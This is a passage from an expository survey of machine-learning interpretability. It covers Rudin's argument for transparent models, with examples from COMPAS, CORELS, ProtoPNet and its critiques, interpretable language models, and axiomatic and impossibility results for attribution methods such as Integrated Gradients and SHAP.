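This is the strongest part of her argument, because it applies even when a surrogate agrees with the model on every case in the data. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The objection is weaker against methods such as LIME, which alter the input and record how the model's output changes. In the example above, LIME could create the missing member of group B and show that the group made no difference. Its explanation would then depend on how the model treats artificial inputs, which causes other problems.

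### The husky and the flute

Rudin also argues that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much to be useful. She shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other of the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. In her words, the maps show where the network is looking, but not what it does with that part of the image. She criticises researchers who show only the map for the correct label. If a method produced identical maps for every class, the correct class's map would still look convincing, even for a model that was always wrong.

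One photograph cannot show how common this is, and some methods, such as Grad-CAM, distinguish between classes. But even a map specific to "husky" marks only a region. It does not show whether the network responded to the colour of the fur, the shape of the ears or something else in that region.

Her other objections concern the people who have to use a black box. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but she suspects that many do not know COMPAS leaves it out. The tool also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms ($1 - 0.99^{130}$) would have at least one error, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs.

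### Three rules against 130 factors

People usually accept a black box because it predicts better. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. In a 2016 call for proposals, the American defence research agency DARPA illustrated the trade-off with a chart of learning methods running from accurate to explainable. Rudin points out that the chart's axes had no units and that it wasn't based on data.

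Her best-known counterexample is a model for the same task as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it from records in Broward County, Florida. The whole model, which predicts arrest within two years, is:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
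3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and of true and false negatives. CORELS finds its rules by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

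where $n$ is the number of training cases and the size is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but theorems that rule out most of them let CORELS find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

The comparison between CORELS and COMPAS is weak evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS is not a deep network and no standard learning algorithm produced it. Experts designed it from surveys, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if its owner published the formula. CORELS therefore shows that a short public model can perform as well as a long secret one in one county. That matters to defendants, but it doesn't show whether a short model can perform as well as a complicated one trained on the same data.

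Her other evidence is more direct. Studies of recidivism found that standard and interpretable methods were about equally accurate for many definitions of the outcome. In a 2018 contest on credit scoring, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included her submitted a transparent model instead, won a special prize and found no difference in accuracy between the two approaches. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

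She also offers a reason to expect good transparent models in many fields. Finite data usually allow many different models to predict almost as well as the best one. She calls these models a Rashomon set and argues that a large, varied set probably includes a simple model. Her evidence for large sets is that methods as different as random forests and neural networks often perform similarly on the same data. She presents this argument as a suspicion, and it does not guarantee that a particular problem has a simple, accurate model. Finding such a model can also be computationally hard and take experts a long time.

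The existence of many good models also complicates explanation. If two models predict equally well from different features, a faithful explanation of one reveals little about the other or about the world. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because an expert can choose the model that makes most sense. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting models that change easily when retrained. Both positions are reasonable, but for different purposes. A court needs to know which rule it is applying, though several rules may be acceptable. A biologist who wants to learn which gene matters can't find out from ten accurate models that each rely on a different gene.

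She therefore makes two proposals for regulators. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the gain in accuracy justified using it.

### Images, text and simple models that mislead

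Almost all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of arrests. Rudin restricts her claim about equal accuracy to data with meaningful features, and accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound waves. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) explain that a convolutional network can build useful features from images because neighbouring pixels are closely related, and edges and textures recur from one photograph to the next. Tables of criminal records have no comparable structure. Rudin and Carlson advise readers with raw data to consider a neural network.

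A list of three rules about pixels would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. For deep networks, the case for transparency therefore depends on whether someone can build a readable model that handles raw data about as well as an opaque one.

Readable models can also mislead. The CORELS list predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no prior offences. Anyone can see this rule and object to it, which is an advantage over COMPAS. But a reader might mistake it for a general fact about young men, when it describes only who got arrested in one Florida county. In a linear model with strongly correlated features, very different weights can perform equally well, so a large weight does not necessarily indicate an important cause.

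The pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective is the standard example of both the benefit and the danger. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model on the same hospital records. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning program produced an explicit rule that treated asthma as protective, which doctors recognised as misleading. The researchers assumed the network had learned the same pattern, feared it had learned others nobody could see, and decided against using it on patients.

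In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that included some pairs of features:

$$g(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_i$ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a small heatmap for two features together, so a doctor can look at every term. The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods it was compared with. It learned the asthma effect too, but as a single visible term that a doctor could correct or remove.

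Readers of the model could spot the mistake only if they knew that asthma is dangerous for a person with pneumonia. Post hoc methods can sometimes catch such errors too. Rudin concedes that even explaining a black box would have revealed that an X-ray classifier had learned to read labels on the images instead of the anatomy.

### ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tried to make image recognition transparent in *This Looks Like That*. Rudin, a co-author, presents their network, ProtoPNet, as evidence that her argument extends beyond tabular data. The group started from how a birdwatcher might justify an identification, by saying that this head looks like that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow.

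ProtoPNet passes a photograph through the convolutional layers of an ordinary network. The output is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers that describes one patch of the image. The next layer contains the prototypes, which are lists of the same length. Each of the 200 bird species in the dataset has ten of them. The network compares every prototype $p_j$ with every patch $z$ and keeps the best match:

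$$g_j = \max_{z} \; \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two lists and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The similarity score $g_j$ is large when some patch nearly coincides with the prototype, and close to zero when all the patches are far away. A final linear layer adds up the evidence to get the score for species $c$:

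$$S_c = \sum_j w_{cj} \, g_j$$

For one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing matched another with a similarity of 4.392. The model multiplies each similarity by a weight and calculates its prediction from these products, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

Training has three stages, which can repeat.

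1. Chen and colleagues fix the final weights at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong answers, the training objective pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species.
2. They replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. A person can now look at the prototype, because it corresponds to part of a real photograph.
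3. They adjust only the final weights, with a penalty that drives the links between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero. This discourages reasoning of the form "it is this bird because it does not look like that one".

They compared six versions of ProtoPNet with the ordinary networks that supplied their convolutional layers, using photographs cropped to the bird. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

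| Convolutional layers from | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

Making the networks transparent lowered their accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and two of the six improved. The best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2 per cent, about two points below the best ordinary network, at 82.3. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets together gave 84.8 per cent, about as good as some of the best published models. But combining ordinary networks usually improves them too, and the combined model has up to 30 prototypes per species for a person to inspect. On uncropped photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8 per cent, while the best published network in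 the comparison reached 86.5.

These results show that a readable final step need not ruin accuracy on images. However, the layers before the prototype layer are still an ordinary convolutional network with millions of weights, and they determine which patches end up close together. A person can therefore check the sum at the end of ProtoPNet but not why two patches received a high similarity score.

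### What counts as similar

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) examined ProtoPNet's similarity score. They reasoned that a person can follow ProtoPNet only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They trained three ProtoPNets on the same bird dataset and found exceptions in both directions.

One experiment used a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. The researchers searched for a change to certain pixels, too small for a person to notice, that would move the match elsewhere. After the change, the network matched the head prototype even more strongly to the bird's stomach. It still classified the species correctly in the altered images they used, even though its explanation was now absurd.

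The other experiment involved no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves faint traces, to the images of 100 of the 200 species and trained new ProtoPNets on the mixture. They then tested the networks on images of those 100 species with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but without the traces, the similarity scores fell sharply and accuracy also fell. The networks had apparently learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, but their explanations, which highlighted heads and wings, did not reveal this.

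The JPEG result is more serious, because images from different cameras or hospitals often differ in compression. Neural networks were already well known to be vulnerable to tiny crafted changes, and few users of a bird classifier need to worry about attacks on its explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

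Prototypes can be ambiguous even without noise, because a prototype marks a region without showing which of its properties matter. This problem is much like the complaint about the husky. To address it, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of the test image and measured how much the similarity score dropped. In one example, ProtoPNet had matched a green patch from a spotted catbird to a patch of a different colour on another species. The dotted texture, contrast and shape mattered for this prototype and the hue did not, although a person would assume that it stood for green plumage. Their method is a post hoc explanation of a model designed not to need one.

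In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), including ProtoPNet designers Chen and Rudin, accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that a single patch often leaves people unsure whether the network is comparing colour or shape. Their version represents each prototype as a small region in the network's internal space instead of a single point, and displays several training patches that fall inside it. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but differ in shape, the viewer can guess, though not confirm, that colour is what matters. Accuracy stayed about the same.

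Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on such models from 2019 to 2025. They list many further problems:

- Some prototypes show background instead of the object.
- The highlighted region does not always coincide with the part of the image that drives the score.
- Training the same model again can produce different prototypes.
- Researchers have no agreed way to measure the quality of the explanations.

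The review concludes that these models are "not intrinsically interpretable in practice", and that their accuracy does not yet compete with that of black boxes. The judgement on accuracy is harsher than the bird results alone would suggest. Most of the work concerns distinguishing similar species or car models, and the review found little on small datasets, high-resolution medical images or pictures that need several labels.

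The review also includes a case where prototypes revealed a network's fault, as Rudin had hoped they would. The network, which classified skin lesions, had learned a prototype consisting of coloured patches, which appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. As with the asthma term, anyone who looked through the prototypes and knew that coloured patches are not a symptom could see the fault.

### Language models built to be readable

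The most capable AI systems are now language models, and nobody designed the leading ones to be transparent. But since 2025, several groups have trained smaller ones with readability as a goal. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the designs. Some force the model to express its intermediate results in terms of named concepts. Others restrict it to combinations of entries from a fixed codebook, which it learns without human labels.

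In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the network itself simpler. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. During training they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, which left each neuron with few connections for a person to trace. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal overall performance.

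One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, a component that moves information between positions uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

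Rudin's argument about surrogates does not cover two tests that Gao and colleagues ran on such accounts. First, they deleted only the circuit's nodes from the full network. This severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuit is necessary as well as sufficient. Second, they used an explanation to predict errors. They thought the circuit for a task about nested lists estimated depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An explanation of one small behaviour can therefore be incomplete and still predict failures that the researchers had not seen.

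These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think it infeasible to train a leading model this way. They also measured the disputed trade-off between interpretability and performance. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits got smaller but the predictions got worse. Larger models did better on both counts, which made the trade-off milder, but it still exists for text, at least with this method.

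They explained only three tasks by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each explanation took about a day. Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined the weights one at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

The company Guide Labs took a route closer to ProtoPNet's. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learned to detect them. The score for each possible next piece of text $y$ is then a sum:

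$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept accounts for. As in ProtoPNet, the contributions are part of the calculation and add up exactly.

The mask symbol in Steerling-8B is also a better baseline input for Integrated Gradients than a black image is for an ordinary image classifier. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so the symbol marked missing words throughout its training, whereas a black image has no such meaning for the classifier.

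Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that the layer had a small effect on how performance scales, and that this effect did not grow with size. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues' result supports Rudin, who has spent years disputing that interpretability reduces capability, although they name her among those concerned that it does.

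This makes only part of the model readable. Madsen and colleagues state that they guarantee answers to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The transformer that computes the concepts is as opaque as ProtoPNet's convolutional layers. The model also found some of the concepts itself, and these have no human label. The paper's measure of how much of a prediction passes through the concept layer counts both kinds. Labels can also be incomplete. In the paper's example, a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the sum would still be exact.

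## Mathematical requirements for an explanation

Unlike the concept contributions in Steerling-8B, a post hoc attribution is not part of the model's calculation, so researchers need some other reason to trust it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore listed properties, called axioms, that any attribution should have, and then looked for a method that has them. They had first considered experiments, but could think of none that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the input.

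A proof that a method satisfies an axiom holds for every dataset, which is one reason Sarpong and Commey use axioms to compare methods, but the proof cannot show that the axiom is worth requiring.

### Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Three axioms matter most:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model scores them differently, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.
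- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however they calculate it.
- **Completeness:** as in Integrated Gradients, the attributions must add up to the change in score from the baseline to the input.

The gradient breaks sensitivity wherever the model saturates. Guided Backpropagation breaks it too. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network $f$ below, which computes the same function as $g$:

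$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

When $x_1$ is 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Guided Backpropagation still gives $x_2$ an attribution of zero, because the method blocks the negative signal passed back to $x_2$.

The same two networks show how a method can break implementation invariance. DeepLIFT passes back changes relative to a baseline instead of derivatives. With input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the number entering the outer ReLU in $f$ rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the ReLU's output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves every contribution and attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. In $g$, the number entering the outer ReLU and its output both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT does not halve the contributions and attributes 2 to $x_1$ and −1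 to $x_2$. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires, but they differ even though the networks compute the same function. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

Among the common methods, only Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy all three axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) confirms implementation invariance for SmoothGrad and SHAP.

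| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Yes | Only in ReLU networks without biases |
| SmoothGrad | Not guaranteed | Yes | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No |
| LIME | Not guaranteed | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP with a single baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

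LIME does not guarantee sensitivity because the neighbourhood it samples may lie entirely on a flat part of the function. Grad-CAM fails implementation invariance because it depends on one internal layer. A designer could add 1 to every cell of a feature map and cancel the effect in the next layer. This could change the heatmap without changing any of the outputs.

More than one method satisfies these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues add two more: a feature that the model ignores must get zero attribution, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Only methods that integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths, satisfy all of these axioms. They also require equal attributions for two features that have equal values and play interchangeable roles. Integrated Gradients,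 which uses the straight-line path, is the only single-path method that also meets this requirement. Some methods that average over paths meet it too, including the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value

A loan application can illustrate how the Shapley value averages over orders. Suppose a model gives the application 0 points at the baseline, 10 with only the applicant's income switched on, 20 with only her savings switched on, and 60 with both.

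| Order | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 50 |
| Savings first | 40 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

The two values add up to 60. Income and savings together add 30 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the calculation gives each feature half of this extra. The values divide the score fairly, but they do not predict the effect of any particular change. Switching savings off in the full application would lower the score by 50 points, not the 35 assigned to savings.

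The user also has to decide what it means for a feature to be "switched off". Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices. The user can replace the missing feature with a fixed baseline value, average over values drawn from the data regardless of the other features, or average only over values that occur together with the known features.

The last two choices can give different results when features are correlated. For example, suppose two columns of data are always equal, each 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. For the input (1, 1), drawing missing values regardless of the other column gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of ½ and $x_2$ zero. If missing values must fit the known ones, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, and each feature gets ¼. The second method credits a feature the model never uses, but it correctly measures how much an observer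 can learn about the output from each column, so an auditor and a forecaster could reasonably choose different methods.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, proposed a further requirement called input invariance. A change to the data that makes no difference to the model should not change the explanation. Their test adds a constant to every input.

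Suppose a pixel has the value $x = 0.5$ and a model calculates $2x + 1$, which gives 2. If the images are re-encoded so that every value is 1 lower, the pixel's value becomes −0.5, and a model that calculates $2x + 3$ also gives 2. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1.

In a full network, changing the biases of the first layer cancels the shift in the same way. If the shift is $m$ and a neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, its new bias is

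$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m$$

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network that took values from −1 to 0. The two networks made identical predictions and classified 98.3 per cent of digits correctly. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation produced the same maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients produced the same maps when the baseline was a black image, but not when it was all zeros. SmoothGrad, which averages another method's maps, produced the same maps for both networks only when that method did.

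Integrated Gradients fails with a zero baseline because zero means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so the two maps compare the digit with different images and should differ. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states a fairer version of the requirement: if the input and the baseline shift together and the model is adjusted to match, the attributions must stay the same. Integrated Gradients meets this version because it uses only the difference between input and baseline and the gradients along the path between them. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, and every baseline they used for Integrated Gradients failed, although a baseline shifted by the same pattern would have passed.

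The test therefore detects when a baseline was chosen for its numerical value rather than for what it represents. Gradient times input has a worse problem, because it always treats zero as the absence of a feature and has no baseline that could be changed to fix this. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, since Guided Backpropagation passes even though it violates all three of the main axioms.

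### Two properties that one map cannot combine

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that two desirable requirements conflict. Their theorem concerns piecewise linear functions, which include every ReLU network. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ within each.

One requirement, weak dependence, is that the map depends only on the $w$ and $b$ of the region that contains the input. The gradient satisfies it. The other is a broad form of completeness: anyone who has the map and the input must be able to work out the score. (With a baseline, they must be able to work out the difference in scores from the two maps and the two inputs.)

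The proof uses the fact that a linear function of $D$ features has $D$ weights and one constant, while a map has only $D$ entries. Different linear functions must therefore share a map, so nobody can recover the score from it. For example, $2x + 1$ and $2x + 3$ both have gradient 2. The proof tacitly assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights. Without that assumption, one could in principle encode two numbers in the digits of one, though this would not help a reader. The conflict also disappears in networks without biases, and when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region.

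Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so it has to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the cost with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. With baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these attributions:

| Input | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
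| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking of the features reverses even though, at all three inputs, a small change in $x_1$ has three times the effect of the same change in $x_2$. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but one should expect it from a method that measures how the score built up from the baseline. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know how a further small change in the input would affect the score.

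Their own solution is to report more numbers. For a ReLU network with biases $b$,

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

so the gradient with respect to the input, together with one term for each bias, satisfies both requirements. This "full gradient" is no longer a map of the input, and when Srinivas and Fleuret compress it into a picture, the picture loses the guarantee. The theorem does not count against a map that promises only one of the two properties.

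### Backward rules that forget the class

Some methods replace the gradient with a rule that passes only positive contributions back through the layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined such methods in *When Explanations Lie*, including Deep Taylor Decomposition and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the neurons of each layer in turn. Under such a rule, each layer multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

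Repeated multiplication of this kind gradually erases the starting point. Suppose the signal starts as (1, 0) to explain "cat" and as (0, 1) to explain "dog", and that every layer applies the same table:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer the signals are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After five layers they are about (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430), and the maps for cat and dog are nearly the same.

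Sixt and colleagues prove that this happens for any infinite sequence of such tables that converges to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are orthogonal, meaning that any two columns have nonzero entries in at least one common row. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the researchers also measured the effect by sending pairs of random signals back through two large image networks. With most of the rules they tested, including some the theorem doesn't cover, the two signals ended up in almost the same direction. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one LRP variant gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel".

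Convolutional layers can slow this convergence. If a layer handles each position separately, columns for different positions are orthogonal, and the signals converge only within each position. Later layers can still brighten or dim whole areas of the map without changing the detail inside them. DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

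The theorem does not apply to methods that use the ordinary gradient, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, or to methods that only query the model, such as LIME. It also does not cover Guided Backpropagation, which is insensitive to later layers in experiments too, but for a different reason. A map from a method the theorem does cover may still be usable if the fine detail it shows predicts the class. Sixt and colleagues suggest brain scans for Alzheimer's disease as a possible case, because the disease affects the whole brain and the images contain no competing object.

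### When an attribution is no better than a guess

People often use a feature's attribution to infer what would happen if that feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite research by Ruishan Liu and colleagues on eligibility rules for cancer trials, which took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can fail completely.

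An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how the model's output would change if a feature changed. For a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One model computes $x/2$. Another computes $x$ up to 1.5 and $3 - x$ after that. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1. But raising the feature above 2 would increase the first model's output and lower the second's.

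The theorem extends this to many features for any method that is complete and "linear". Linear here has a narrow meaning: if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
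- The possible models include enough functions made of linear pieces to combine any local behaviour of interest with different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user looks at the attribution and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the score reacts to small changes in this feature. Across all the models allowed,

$$\text{lowest detection rate} \le \text{highest false-alarm rate}$$

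Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin could do as well. The theorem shows that the user's inference fails even though the attribution methods satisfy the theorem's requirements. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

This guarantee concerns the worst case, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method performed close to random guessing, but each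 test concerned a single pixel, and few people use a heatmap to ask about one pixel.

The theorem does not rule out every method. In a small enough neighbourhood, a user can answer questions about small changes perfectly with the gradient. All the usual methods work if the model is linear. A user can also query the model directly, which takes many queries but answers the question the user asked. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten features whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 queries would detect a dependence of the size they specify more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms.

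*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions if the features in one group are correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate why groups matter with a bicycle, which remains recognisable when any one pixel is missing but perhaps not when a whole wheel is.

### Stability

Many researchers also want an explanation to stay much the same when the input hardly changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if a second image looks the same to a person and gets the same label, but has a substantially different saliency map. They tested the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 correctly classified photographs, and found pairs in which the highlighted area moved from the object to something irrelevant. In medicine,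 such a misleading map could lead a doctor to take a biopsy from the wrong place. The researchers searched for these pairs deliberately, so their result shows that explanations can be made misleading on purpose but doesn't measure how often maps change by accident.

They trace the problem to the many linear pieces of a deep network. A tiny step across the border between two pieces can change the gradient's direction. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has one such border, where $x_1 = x_2$. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.01, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, 1.01), although its output is 1.01 at both points.

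Both gradients are correct, because the function depends on $x_1$ alone at one point and on $x_2$ alone at the other. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes this point in reply to the studies of fragility, arguing that a network can keep the same label while changing how it arrives at it, and that a faithful method should then change its attributions.

The reply does not justify every change in a map, because the size of the change depends on the method as well as the model. For the same function with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients jumps from (1.01, 0) to (0, 1.01) between the two points, while the Shapley values move only from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51).

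Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, tried to allow for the model's part by comparing the change in an explanation with the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, restrict the comparison itself. They count two inputs as similar only if they are close together and the model gives the predicted class nearly the same logit:

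$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert \le \rho$$

They generate many such inputs $\tilde{x}$ for each image and measure the average distance between the attributions for $x$ and for $\tilde{x}$. To test whether this measure evaluates the attribution method separately from the model, they trained a good and a bad network on each of three sets of images, including chest X-rays. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, as it should if it reflects the methods alone, while an older measure ranked them differently.

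That is encouraging, but a consistent ranking can still be wrong. The two points near the border of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ have the same output and would count as similar, although the function depends on a different feature at each. The limit on the logit was also loose in practice. Kiourti and colleagues chose a high $\delta$, which is 5 in the examples they show. If the other logits stay fixed, raising a class's logit by 5 multiplies its odds by almost 150.

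Their results also show why stability is not a sufficient requirement. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful by a separate measure based on removing features, while Integrated Gradients was less stable and more faithful. A method could even be perfectly stable while ignoring its input, by returning the same explanation for every photograph.

Some instability comes from random sampling in the explanation method. With LIME, SmoothGrad and most practical versions of SHAP, two runs on the same model and photograph can rank the features differently. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) treat each attribution as a distribution over runs and calculate how far down the list of features the ranking remains reliable.

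## Randomisation tests

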